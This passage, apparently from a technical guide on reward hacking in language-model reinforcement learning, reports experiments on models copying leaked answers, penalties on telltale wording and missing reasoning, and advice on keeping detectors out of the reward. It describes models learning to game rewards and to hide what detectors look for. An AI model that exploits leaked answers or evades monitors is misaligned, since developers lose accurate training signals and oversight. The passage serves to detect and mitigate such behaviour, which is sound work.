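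Moya and colleagues tested the method on the digit-replacement task with the misleading hint, using five seeds and 320 responses per run. The figures are averages on test prompts.

| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | none | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 97.2% | 1.7% |
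| Projected correction | half | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection | all | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection | half | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| Correction without projection | a quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection sped up learning but did not improve the final result. Under full auditing, 85.0% of responses were correct after five of the twenty rounds with the projection, compared with 65.6% without it.

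The unprojected version is close to an ordinary penalty on audited errors, except that it bypasses GRPO's group comparison. Its success suggests that accurate labels mattered more than the projection. The labels here were exact and easy to obtain because a program could check all twelve digits. For leaked answers, an auditor would have to find out where each answer came from. Seventy-two such audits are feasible, but a real run is much longer and its labels would contain mistakes.

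### Penalising wording and missing reasoning

Two other penalties target how a response is written. In an early training run of Mellum 2, the version meant to answer directly began writing out its reasoning, with passages full of "wait" and "let me check". The leaked text was reasoning rather than a reference answer, but developers could apply the same penalty to phrases such as "the reference solution".

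Kojic and colleagues counted trigger words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" in correct responses and multiplied the reward by a factor that shrank in three tiers as the count rose. They exempted tasks where such words belong in the output. Near the end of training, mathematics responses averaged 7.3 trigger words without the penalty and 0.6 with it.

Shorter responses account for part of that drop. The count per 1,000 characters fell from 0.75 to 0.21, so the responses must have shrunk to roughly a third of their original length. This is a success for a model meant to be brief, but a lower phrase count in copied answers would mean only that the wording had changed, as *TeachBack* found in its tests.

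*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* penalises medical answers that come without reasoning:

total reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The answer penalty uses embeddings to compare the model's reasoning with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the closest match exceeds a threshold, its similarity becomes the penalty. A correct answer with a similarity of 0.8 loses half of that, 0.4, and still earns 0.6. The structure penalty applies when the model writes too much before the tag that opens its reasoning.

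On questions like those in training, the measured hacking rate fell for both models tested, from 23% to 5% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 11% to 6% for Llama-3.2-3B. On a different set of health questions, it fell from 45% to 20% for Qwen but rose from 32% to 36% for Llama.

A separate breakdown gives little evidence that the penalty reduces unexplained answers. The overall violation rate fell from 13% to 2%, but nearly all the violations concerned structure. Answers without reasoning made up at most 1% of responses even without the penalty, so it had almost none to remove. The experiment also used the same rules to set the penalties and measure the results, and it had only 200 test questions per dataset.

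### Keeping some detectors out of the reward

Training against a detector can teach a model to hide what the detector looks for, so developers should keep some detectors out of the reward and use them only to check the run. They shouldn't use these detectors to filter rollouts either, because filtering also affects what the model learns.

The replacement test and blind human labels on a stratified sample are good ways to check flagged responses. Both are too slow to run on every rollout, but they rely on different evidence from a text match. A second judge with the same prompt is a weaker check.

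If the detector used in the reward finds fewer leaks but the independent checks do not show a drop, the developer should pause training on the affected tasks and look again for how the model is getting the answers. Adding the independent checks to the reward would leave the developer with no independent way to test the next repair.

### Choosing what to do

In the table below, a flag is confirmed if the session log shows where the answer came from, if the response changes in a rerun with a replaced answer, or if the same text earns reward on unrelated problems. A flag based only on a text match, a judge's verdict or an early answer is treated as a suspicion.

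| Type of leak | Confirmed | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a prompt, error message or metadata | Repair the environment, discard the affected rollouts and check for the same leak elsewhere | Discard the rollout and rerun with a replaced answer |
| Solution fetched from files, version history or the network | Close the route. Until then, give zero reward, or a penalty on problems the policy rarely solves | Discard the rollout and read the session log |
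| Copied answer with a sound derivation | Treat it as a copy, so that looking for answers earns nothing | Keep the reward and add the rollout to the audit sample |
| Template that a judge accepts | Retrain or replace the judge and regrade stored responses | Remove the repeated text and grade the rest |
| Constant answer | Change the scoring so that a constant earns nothing | Count how often the answer appears across problems |
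| Mention of a hidden reference in a sound answer | Correct the training prompt or data, and discount the reward slightly if the wording persists | Keep the reward |
| Answer recalled from memory | Replace the problem with a new one | Keep the reward and test the policy on new problems |
| Copying that continues after the repair | Return to a checkpoint from before the habit began | Run the replacement test on saved checkpoints |
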